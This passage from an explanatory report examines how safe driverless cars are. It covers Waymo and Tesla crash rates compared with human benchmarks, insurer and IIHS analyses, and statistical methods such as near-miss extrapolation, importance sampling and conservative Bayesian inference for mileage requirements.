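Waymo's injury rate doesn't vary much between cities, while the human benchmark more than triples from Phoenix to San Francisco. The cities' percentages therefore differ mostly because of the human benchmark, and an error in a city's benchmark would directly affect that city's percentage.

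The overall injury figures correspond to about 183 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. With that many crashes, chance alone leaves the reduction between 79 and 85 percent. For serious crashes, Waymo's percentages imply only three, two in San Francisco and one in the Phoenix area, against an expected 58. The published reduction is 95 percent, but three crashes are compatible with a reduction of 85 to 99 percent. Waymo gives a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, but human drivers would have averaged only 1.9 over the same distance and would have had a 15 percent chance of none.

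Waymo's successive releases have reported similar reductions in crashes compared with human drivers. The release covering 170 million miles reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes. At 220 million miles, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported reductions of 94 percent and 82 percent. Earlier, Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* counted 13 airbag crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco through 2024, 83 percent fewer than the 78 Waymo estimated for human drivers.

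The gains differ more by type of crash than by release. These are the injury crashes:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles, lateral | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
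| Secondary (later impacts in a crash that others began) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The reduction in front-to-rear airbag crashes is also small, at 41 percent. This may be partly because a driver has less control over being hit from behind than over running into someone, but Waymo's table doesn't separate the two kinds of crash. How a car is driven can also affect whether it gets hit from behind. Scanlon and colleagues mention that crashes in which a Waymo is hit from behind come about in noticeably different ways from those involving human drivers.

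Kusano and other Waymo researchers published a peer-reviewed version of the analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), when the fleet had driven 56.7 million miles. Intersection crashes already showed the largest reduction. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human records, without using mileage, and reaches a compatible result. If intersection crashes fall by a larger percentage than crashes overall, they become a smaller share of the total. This approach can include companies that publish no mileage, but it can't show whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

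### What the insurers found

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, which other people bring when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises its results as 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims. Liability claims leave out many crashes that somebody else caused, so these percentages measure something different from Waymo's crash counts, which include crashes regardless of fault.

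The most useful outside analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. Waymo adjusts for under-reporting by scaling up the human figures to include crashes that nobody reported. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers instead kept only the company-reported crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police. A crash qualified if an airbag deployed, for example, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not enough.

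The researchers began with crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of duplicates, along with ineligible incidents such as those off public roads or with the automation switched off. They judged 22 percent of the remaining 736 crashes to be police-reportable. Sixty-four of the police-reportable crashes involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles. That is about 1.3 per million miles, 68 percent below the human rate for the same places and years. Another 50 involved Cruise vehicles and 10 involved Zoox, but no one can calculate rates for those companies without their mileage.

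Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 percent higher in Austin. The Austin result is weak evidence because Waymo began only limited operation there in 2024 and the sample was small. Waymo's later Austin figures, from 21.1 million miles, show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, but the two results aren't directly comparable because IIHS counted a broader class of crashes.

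The San Francisco result is harder to explain, and incomplete crash records can't fully account for it. In June 2025 Waymo stopped showing police-reported crashes on its safety page, saying that California records miss many crashes with only property damage. This would make the state's human drivers look safer than they are. But the same gap should affect Los Angeles, where IIHS still found a large reduction.

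The two analyses agree closely on injury crashes, where IIHS found 81 percent fewer, but differ on minor ones. An early Waymo study at 7.1 million miles also found a larger reduction in injury crashes (80 percent) than in police-reported crashes (55 percent). IIHS suggests that one reason driverless cars may do less well on minor crashes is that their expensive sensors can push the damage from even a light impact over the reporting threshold.

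### Deaths

At least three fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo:

- In January 2025, an empty Waymo was among the vehicles in a fatal crash in San Francisco. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* calls this the first fatal crash involving a truly driverless vehicle. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had a safety driver.
- On 14 September 2025, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian when a motorcycle ran into its rear left corner. The federal report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces, describes the rider falling into the road. According to Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025), another car then ran over the rider and fled. The Waymo was empty.
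- On 7 August 2026 in Dallas, a car hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports from the police account.

The Dallas crash happened after Waymo's June cut-off, in a city that Waymo's comparison doesn't yet cover. Excluding it leaves two known fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. At the 2024 national rate of about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, a fleet would be expected to have about three over that distance and would have a 43 percent chance of two or fewer. This calculation is rough, because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways and counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. But having two fatal crashes when about three are expected is not evidence that Waymo's rate is either lower or higher than the national one.

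Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It has already published a human benchmark for fatal crashes and says it will run the comparison once it calculates that a difference could be detected.

For now, the 95 percent reduction in serious crashes does not establish a 95 percent reduction in deaths. The San Francisco and Tempe crashes probably account for two of the three crashes in the serious category, which includes deaths. Nearly all of the measured gain would then come from injuries that people survived. Both numbers are tiny, and a human-driven car struck the rider in Tempe, but inferring a reduction in deaths from a reduction in serious crashes is the kind of extrapolation between severity levels that the RAVE paper warns about.

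### Which human drivers?

Waymo's benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Critics say a machine should have to beat a competent driver. Waymo replies that it is measuring the effect on existing traffic, as researchers did for earlier safety technology, and that nobody knows how many miles sober or attentive people drive. Scanlon and colleagues cite one attempt at a stricter standard, in which Goodall used studies of instrumented cars to estimate crash rates for a sober, rested, attentive and cautious "model driver".

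The benchmark injury rate is 5.6 times Waymo's, so a group of careful drivers would need 82 percent fewer injury crashes than the local average to match Waymo. Koopman and Widen caution that differences in roads, vehicles, drivers and victims can change human rates by factors of four or five. But Waymo has already adjusted for roads and location, so the remaining factors can explain less of the gap.

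The age of the car is one of those factors. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a new vehicle's automatic emergency braking prevents many crashes and its automated driver causes some extra ones. The vehicle can then have a better record than an average fleet full of older cars, even though the automation makes it less safe. The second Swiss Re study tested for this by using cars from model years 2018 to 2021 as an additional benchmark. Waymo's advantage fell only slightly, from 88 to 86 percent for property damage and from 92 to 90 percent for bodily injury. These percentages imply that the newer cars had roughly 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, which is not enough to account for Waymo's results.

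Professional drivers are another natural comparison for a taxi service, but Waymo says that no public data on taxis or ride-hailing cover a wide enough range of crashes and miles. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared driverless Waymo and Cruise cars with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hailing services in San Francisco. At the time, Waymo had reported only about 1 million driverless miles there and Cruise about 750,000, too few to support many conclusions about injuries.

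The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city that wants to know what happens when driverless taxis replace ordinary traffic should compare them with the average local driver. A sober person deciding whether to drive home or call a Waymo should use the stricter comparison, under which the advantage is probably smaller than 82 percent, by an unknown amount.

### Empty cars and extra trips

A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, which could lower its injury rate even if it drives no better than a human. Waymo says that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anybody is on board. The reduction in airbag crashes is 82 percent, the same as for injury crashes, so empty seats can't explain much of the difference between Waymo's injury rate and that of human drivers.

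Empty miles also matter because they are extra driving. If half of the fleet's miles were empty, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become 1.34 per million miles with a passenger, still 64 percent below the benchmark for all vehicles.

If a driverless mile carries 18 percent of the risk of a human-driven one, Waymo's service would cause a net increase in crashes only if it added more than 5.6 driverless miles for each human-driven mile it displaced. Waymo wrongly puts the threshold at an increase of more than 80 percent in total driving. A ride that replaces a bus trip or a walk displaces no human-driven miles, so every mile of it adds a little risk. The same issue affects Waymo's statement that at least 841 people avoided injuries, which assumes that people would otherwise have driven all 271.3 million miles themselves.

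This may be one reason the benefit is hard to see in city statistics. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) reports that traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025, and deaths from 26 to 27. (The article calls the rise in injuries 2.6 percent, but its own counts make it 0.4 percent.) Waymo's rates imply about 500 fewer injury crashes in the Bay Area over the life of the service, including ones that nobody would have reported. Even if that is correct, it would lower the city's annual count by only a few percent, which other changes in traffic could easily hide. The city's totals therefore neither refute nor support Waymo's figures.

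### Who does the counting

Waymo employees built the benchmarks, wrote the main studies and maintain the safety page. They publish their crash lists, mileage by area and human crash counts so that others can repeat the analysis, and several of the papers have passed peer review. But a company with this much data can still choose which results to report and when. Scanlon and colleagues themselves warn about "cherry-picking" and waiting for a result to become significant before reporting it. They recommend publishing benchmarks before the miles accumulate.

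Waymo's changes to its page show how hard it is for outsiders to judge such choices. Besides removing police-reported crashes, Waymo ended its comparison for crashes with any property damage after NHTSA changed its order in June 2025. Under the new rule, a company must report a crash with less than $1,000 of damage if its car hit something or was the only vehicle, but not necessarily if another car hit it. No human crash data follow that pattern, so Waymo had a sound reason to end this comparison. Together, however, the two decisions left only the more serious outcomes on the page, for which Waymo's advantage is larger. The police-reported results remained available for download.

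The IIHS study best addresses concerns about authorship because its researchers decided for themselves which crashes to count, but it isn't fully independent. Its lead author, Eric Teoh, also co-wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff, and its mileage came from Waymo, as it does in every such study. Federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, but nobody outside the company audits the mileage used to calculate its crash rates. IIHS concluded that the present reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

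### What an average leaves out

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, agree that automated vehicles should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but they don't consider this sufficient. They also require, among other things, that the vehicles not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. They cite Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which many people would reject even though it saves 900 lives overall.

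Waymo's record so far shows no sign that passengers' safety comes at the expense of people outside the car. Compared with the human benchmark, injury crashes are down by 93 percent for pedestrians, 86 percent for cyclists and 82 percent for motorcyclists. People in other cars also benefit, but less than people in the Waymo. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo itself are 95 percent less frequent than the benchmark. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those in which an airbag deployed only in another vehicle. Waymo has about 0.24 of these per million miles, against 0.55 for human drivers, a reduction of a little over half.

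Police records can't be used to compare driverless cars with human drivers for every group that Koopman and Widen mention, such as road workers, people with disabilities or people with darker skin. For most of these groups, nobody has estimated a crash rate per mile for human drivers.

Crash records omit harms that don't involve a crash. Hawkins reports in *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* that safety advocates regard Waymo's data as incomplete. A later essay by Koopman, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, lists robotaxis that blocked fire trucks, drove past stopped school buses and stalled in intersections during a power cut. Waymo's reply covers only part of this, because the crash count includes a collision with a Waymo stopped in the road but not the late arrival of a fire engine that the same Waymo delayed. Human drivers also block fire engines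 and pass school buses, but no comparable figures exist for them, so the rates cannot yet be compared. The school-bus violations led Waymo to recall its software in December 2025, when its published injury rate was more than 80 percent below the benchmark.

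## Using supervised miles, near-misses and simulation in place of crashes

Even Waymo hasn't driven far enough to measure its death rate. One way around the shortage of miles is to count something more common than a severe crash and work out the crash rate from it:

crashes per mile = substitute events per mile × crashes per substitute event

A fleet can measure the first factor quickly, but the second is as hard to measure as the crash rate itself, so anyone who uses a substitute has to assume a value for it. Supervised driving instead provides real crashes and many miles of data, but a human helps prevent crashes during those miles.

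### Tesla's supervised miles

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's Level 2 system for customers' cars. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026), customers were using it for over 20 million miles a day in early 2026, about 35 times Waymo's daily driverless mileage. Electrek reports that Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, said in January 2026 that safe unsupervised driving would take about 10 billion miles of data, after earlier suggesting 6 billion. His figure is a guess about how much data Tesla needs to develop the system, not a threshold for proving safety like those in the RAND study.

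No number of supervised miles can show how often the car would crash without a driver. Suppose FSD would crash every 50,000 miles on its own, and drivers prevent 99% of those crashes. The supervised crash rate would then be one per 5 million miles. The rate would be the same if FSD would crash every 500,000 miles on its own and drivers prevented 90% of those crashes, even though the first system would crash ten times as often without a driver.

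Tesla argues in *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application for European approval, that the driver and the system should be judged together, since driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over are part of the system's safety. This is reasonable for a customer deciding whether to switch FSD on, but it doesn't show whether the car would be safe without a driver.

Even for that customer, the result depends heavily on the comparison group. These are figures that Tesla published in 2026, as relayed by Electrek and Drive Tesla Canada:

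| Group | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 0.45 |
| Teslas driven manually, without them | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| US average | 660,000 | 1.52 |

FSD's rate is 88 percent below the US average. The fairer comparison is with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, and FSD's rate is 58 percent below theirs.

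The US average also uses a different definition of a major collision. For its own cars, Tesla mostly counts collisions in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys. For the US average, it counts all vehicles in police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Airbags did not deploy in many of these vehicles, so the US average includes milder crashes. Tesla replies that this measure is the closest official match in severity, and that human drivers leave many crashes unreported.

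The road mix matters too. Tesla gives these North American figures for January to October 2025, with collisions per million miles:

| Road | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD rate | Manual rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |

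With all roads pooled, FSD's collision rate is 61 percent lower than that of manually driven cars with active safety features. If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as those cars, its rate would have been 48 percent lower. With 382 FSD collisions, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

FSD's lower crash rate could still come from differences in driving conditions within each type of road. Tesla acknowledges that it doesn't control for weather, traffic density, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose when to use FSD based on these conditions. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman argues that FSD probably gets the easier miles, citing reports that it switches off in sun glare. Tesla also attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver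 takes over from FSD and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash under manual driving.

Selection of this kind could explain the whole 48 percent only if the manual miles were about twice as dangerous as the FSD miles on the same type of road. Nobody outside Tesla has the data to rule that out. Koopman concludes from Tesla's November 2025 report that FSD could be safer or more dangerous than manual driving in comparable conditions. The breakdown by road class reduces this uncertainty but doesn't eliminate it.

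EVWire (2026) relays Tesla's figures for five European countries from April to July 2026, which show no highway collisions in 26.0 million FSD miles and 88 in 266.8 million miles for manually driven Teslas. At that rate, FSD would have had about 8.6 collisions, and the chance of having none would have been about 1 in 5,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but easier miles and attentive drivers could still explain the difference, and more miles won't rule them out.

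Tesla's reports also omit deaths. Koopman adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them, and that Tesla received no data from several fatal ones. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was reportedly on, and notes that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn.

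Tesla's safety record may also be getting worse. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter article, Motorhead (2026), a critic of Tesla, counts 950 airbag crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance from January to September 2026 and says that crashes grew faster than miles. The share of FSD miles driven off highways rose from 36 to 42 percent over roughly the past year. At the 2025 rates in the table, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by only about 7 percent, so a much larger rise would need another explanation.

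### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla's robotaxis have driven far fewer miles. On an earnings call in July, the company's head of AI claimed that they had covered 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin, where Tesla also operates, is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes in 380,000 miles and have a 29 percent chance of none.

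The claim also depends on what counts as notable. In the federal reports, Motorhead finds three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, for a total of 24 in nearly 2 million driverless miles, or about 12 per million. This rate isn't comparable with the human rate for police-reported crashes, because companies must report even minor contact to NHTSA.

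If both mileage totals are right, the robotaxis had six to nine crashes in their first 380,000 miles, or 16 to 24 per million, and 15 to 18 in roughly the next 1.6 million, or about 9 to 11 per million. The counts are too small to establish an improvement, but they don't show the deterioration that Motorhead infers from the later months.

Motorhead identifies five Tesla robotaxi crashes in which a remote operator was driving, but Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Three of them have happened since Tesla began removing its onboard safety monitors in January 2026. Miles driven by a remote operator do not belong in the driverless total or its crash rate.

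The newest claims are even harder to interpret. In *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, Loynds (2026) describes eight crashes in the first two months of service for Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, but nobody can calculate a crash rate without its mileage. In December, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised miles. It probably did, since the driverless total was still below 2 million at the end of September.

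### Disengagements

A company that tests with drivers on board can also count disengagements, which occur when control passes from the automated system to the driver. California requires companies that test there to report disengagements every year. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* used 51 months of Waymo's reports, covering 528 disengagements, to test how well past disengagements predict future ones.

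Littlewood and Strigini examined this method for software. It extrapolates from the improvement in reliability as engineers fix faults. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to the distances between failures and extends it. The researchers used eight such models, each predicting the median distance to the next disengagement from the earlier data. Because Waymo reported monthly totals, they had to place the disengagements at random points within each month.

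The models' predictions differed, and most were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, so the researchers recalibrated them. For example, if events that a model gives a 50 percent chance have been happening 70 percent of the time, recalibration adjusts its later predictions to match. After recalibration, most of the models predicted a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, that median implies an average of 10,000 to 11,500 miles, so they were roughly fifty times as frequent as human drivers' police-reported crashes are today. With events this common, a company can see a trend early and use it to plan its testing.

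The study rejects using the same forecasts as evidence of safety. A software update could make the vehicle much worse, and the model would keep predicting the old trend until the next failure. Even hundreds of good predictions don't justify high confidence in a prediction made after the latest change.

Disengagements also depend on the driver. As the system improves, drivers may trust it more, pay less attention and fail to intervene when they should. A company judged on its disengagement rate also has a reason to tell drivers to intervene less, which would lower the rate without making the system safer. In either case, disengagements per mile would fall while crashes per disengagement rose.

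### Near-misses

Near-misses depend less on a driver's judgment. A car's sensors can record the smallest gap to the other road user in every encounter, for instance as the number of seconds before they would collide if neither changed course. Researchers can then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics for rare extremes, to extrapolate from small gaps to a gap of zero, which is a collision.

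The analyst first chooses a threshold, such as one second, and keeps only the encounters with smaller gaps. Let y be how far a gap falls below the threshold, so that a gap of 0.8 seconds has a y of 0.2. If the threshold is strict enough, then under fairly general conditions the probability that an encounter exceeds any given y is close to:

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) describes the typical size of y, and ξ (xi) describes how quickly more extreme cases become rarer. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The analyst estimates both numbers from the near-misses, calculates the probability at y = 1, and multiplies it by the number of near-misses per mile.

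For example, suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters with gaps under one second in a million miles, and σ is 0.1 seconds. The estimated crash rate then depends on ξ as follows:

| ξ | Estimated crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 |
| −0.05 | 0.001 |
| 0 | 0.045 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 |

With 1,000 near-misses, the 95 percent margin of error on ξ is about ±0.06. If the best estimate were zero, the data would be compatible with all three middle rows, even though the highest of their crash rates is about 300 times the lowest. The method produces an estimate before the first crash, but that estimate may be too imprecise to use. Different measures of closeness can also lead to significantly different conclusions about the same driving, as Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson showed in 2017.

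Extrapolating from near-misses to collisions fails altogether if the two arise in different ways. When a car sees pedestrians late and brakes hard, it will stop at a range of short distances from them, and a collision is the extreme end of that range. But if the car never detects a pedestrian, it may hit them at full speed with no earlier near-misses on its record.

Tesla's data allow a check on a simpler use of near-misses, in which the analyst assumes that crashes fall by the same percentage as near-misses do. Tesla treats each activation of automatic emergency braking as a sign that a crash was imminent. The table compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have the same feature:

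| Road | Reduction in emergency braking | Reduction in major collisions | Activations per major collision, manual | Activations per major collision, FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 73% | 45% | 557 | 263 |
| Arterial | 80% | 69% | 383 | 239 |
| Urban collector | 81% | 50% | 304 | 115 |
| Local access | 84% | 40% | 344 | 94 |

Judging by the braking data, crashes on local roads should have fallen by 84 percent, but major collisions fell by only 40 percent. Local roads had the largest reduction in emergency braking of any road type, but the smallest reduction in collisions. There are more collisions per emergency-braking activation with FSD on than with it off, perhaps because FSD avoids many ordinary close calls but not the situations that cause severe crashes. Whatever the reason, the number of crashes per near-miss in manual driving can't be used to estimate crashes with FSD.

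### Simulated traffic that is deliberately dangerous

In a simulator, a company can make dangerous events more common and then correct for having done so. The technique is called importance sampling.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in a tenth of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one per 100,000 trips, so 10 million ordinary simulated trips would produce about 100 crashes.

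Now suppose the simulator stages a dangerous cut-in on every second trip. In 2,000 trips it will produce about 1,000 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Because the cut-ins are 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, each crash is counted as 1/5,000 of a crash. The estimate is 100/5,000, or 0.02 crashes in 2,000 trips, which is again one per 100,000. It is about as precise as the earlier estimate but requires one five-thousandth of the trips.

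The correction works only if the simulator has the right frequency for real cut-ins. If they actually happen on one trip in 5,000, the true crash rate is twice the estimate, and running more simulations won't reveal the error.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a full test that University of Michigan researchers built on this principle. The test starts with simulated traffic that imitates recorded human driving, including errors such as briefly failing to notice a nearby car. At each moment, the program identifies the vehicle most likely to cause a crash with the car under test, based on how probable each dangerous manoeuvre is and how likely it is to end in a collision. It makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely and leaves the other vehicles' behaviour unchanged. Each crash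 then gets a weight equal to the probability of the whole sequence of events in natural traffic divided by its probability in the test.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. Over about 3,500 simulated laps of the university's test track, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3.00 per million miles. It also passed only 6 of 14 separate tests of basic skills. When a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, Autoware had a collision in 79 percent of runs.

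The estimate depends on several choices. The researchers adjusted how often the simulated human drivers make errors to reproduce real crash statistics. These drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, very close to the real figure for Michigan, but the match is weaker evidence of realism than it would be without that tuning. The researchers also gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects, which excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them. The tests covered daytime driving in good weather at speeds up to 30 miles per hour.

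Another limitation is that the program rates how dangerous a manoeuvre is by how well a human driver would cope with it. If the automated car has a fault that makes it crash in traffic a human would find easy, the program won't make that traffic more common. The correction remains valid, but such crashes appear no more often than in ordinary simulation.

The test was useful for finding faults. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its route around an entering car, but only when the two vehicles were in particular positions. The researchers reported the problem and the developers fixed it.

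A Tesla with an older version of FSD also passed all ten of the skills tests that were tried on a real track. Even if those ten had been a random sample of such situations, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 percent.

Autoware's crash rate is high enough that importance sampling was hardly necessary. At 3 crashes per 1,000 miles, 32,000 miles of ordinary simulation would produce the 96 crashes needed to estimate the rate to within 20 percent. For a car that crashes as rarely as people do, the same precision would take 32 million miles. Importance sampling would reduce the simulated driving needed by far more, but the estimate would also depend on accurate frequencies for much rarer events.

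## Combining mileage with evidence gathered before driving

Testing in simulation and on closed tracks gives a company some reason to think its cars are safe before they carry anyone. Bayes' theorem can combine this earlier evidence with the driving record, which may reduce the miles the company still has to drive. It is hard, however, to choose a prior probability that accurately reflects what the company knew beforehand.

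### How much the starting belief matters

An assessor starts with a prior, which gives every possible death rate x a weight according to how plausible it seems. If the fleet then has k deaths in n miles, the assessor multiplies each weight by the probability of such a record at that rate, which is proportional to:

xᵏ × (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The assessor then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The total weight on rates of p or less is now the probability that the fleet's true rate is no higher than p.

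Assessors who don't want to commit themselves often pick a standard prior. The uniform prior gives equal weight to every rate from 0 to 1. This follows the principle of indifference, which *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes as the rule for someone with no prior knowledge. Some regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior instead, which puts more weight near 0 and near 1. Zhao and colleagues compared the two. The table gives the miles each requires for 95 percent confidence in three different claims:

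| Deaths on record | Claimed rate per 100 million miles | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.09 | 275 million | 176 million |
| 1 | 0.412 | 1.15 billion | 948 million |
| 43 | 0.872 | 6.40 billion | 6.33 billion |

The choice of prior changes the required mileage by about 1 percent when the record contains 43 deaths, but when it contains none, the uniform prior requires 56 percent more driving than the Jeffreys prior. The uniform prior's requirement of 275 million miles matches the RAND figure for a record without a death. However, this prior is a strange description of anyone's beliefs, because it implies a 99 percent chance that the car kills someone more often than once every 100 miles.

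### Asking for only part of a belief

Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a statement such as "I am 80 percent confident that the rate is below this figure", which many assessors could defend even though few could defend a complete prior. It considers every prior that fits the statement and reports the lowest final confidence that any of them would give. The method goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts from an expert's claim and the doubt that remains about it.

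In the version for automated vehicles, the assessor supplies three numbers:

- The engineering goal, ε (epsilon), is the death rate that the developers were trying to achieve.
- The prior confidence, θ (theta), is the probability that they achieved it.
- The floor is a rate below which no car could go, since a tyre can burst however good the software is.

Zhao and colleagues proved what follows from these numbers for any claimed rate p that is less strict than the goal. The least favourable prior puts all its weight on just two rates. One of them, x₁, lies between the floor and the goal and has weight θ. The other, x₃, lies at the claimed rate or above it and has weight 1 − θ. Writing L(x) for xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is:

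θL(x₁) / (θL(x₁) + (1 − θ)L(x₃))

Two rates are enough to describe the worst case consistent with the assessor's three numbers. The possible rates fall into three ranges: those that meet the goal, those that miss the goal but satisfy the claim, and those that violate the claim. Within each range, a single well-chosen rate has the same effect on the final answer as any spread of weight, so the worst case needs at most three rates. Weight in the middle range only helps the claim, and the assessor's numbers don't require any there, so the worst case puts all of that weight in the range that violates the claim, leaving two rates.

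The sceptic still has two points to place. The good one goes at whichever good rate makes the actual record least likely, and the bad one at whichever bad rate makes it most likely. If nobody has died, the good point goes at the goal itself and the bad point just above the claim, because a clean record is less likely at higher rates.

### 69 million miles or 476 million

For a clean record, setting the guaranteed confidence to c and solving for the mileage gives:

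n = ln[(1 − θ)c / (θ(1 − c))] / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues took the RAND study's human death rate, 1.09 per 100 million miles, as the claim, and a rate 100 times lower as the goal. At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives these distances:

| Prior confidence that the fleet is 100 times safer than people | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
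| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who is 90 percent confident starts at odds of 9 to 1 and needs to reach 19 to 1, or 95 percent, so the driving only has to roughly double the odds. An assessor who is 10 percent confident starts at 1 to 9, so the driving has to multiply the odds by 171. RAND's 275 million miles correspond to a starting confidence of just under 50 percent, although RAND's confidence level and the assessor's confidence mean different things.

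The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Suppose an assessor with a θ of 90 percent wants to know the fleet's expected death rate instead of the probability that it satisfies the claim. After 10 million clean miles, the prior that gives the highest expected rate puts its bad point at about 10 deaths per 100 million miles. Reusing that prior to test the claim gives 96 percent confidence, but only 91 percent is guaranteed. A rate of 10 would mean more deaths than a rate just above 1.09, but 10 million clean miles are fairly strong evidence against it, so it lowers confidence in the claim less. Zhao and colleagues warn that this kind of mistake always makes the result too optimistic.

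### One death, and claims beyond the goal

Zhao and colleagues also considered a stricter claim of 0.412 deaths per 100 million miles, 62 percent below the human rate. With the same goal and a θ of 90 percent, supporting that claim would require 186 million miles with no deaths, or 3.88 billion with one.

The requirement rises so steeply because, after a death, the sceptic can move the good point from the goal to the floor, the lowest rate allowed, where a death is least likely. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death per 10¹⁵ miles. At that rate, a fleet would have about a 1 in 260,000 chance of a death in 3.88 billion miles. The sceptic can therefore say that either this very unlikely event has happened or the claim is false, and it takes billions more miles to make the second explanation equally hard to believe.

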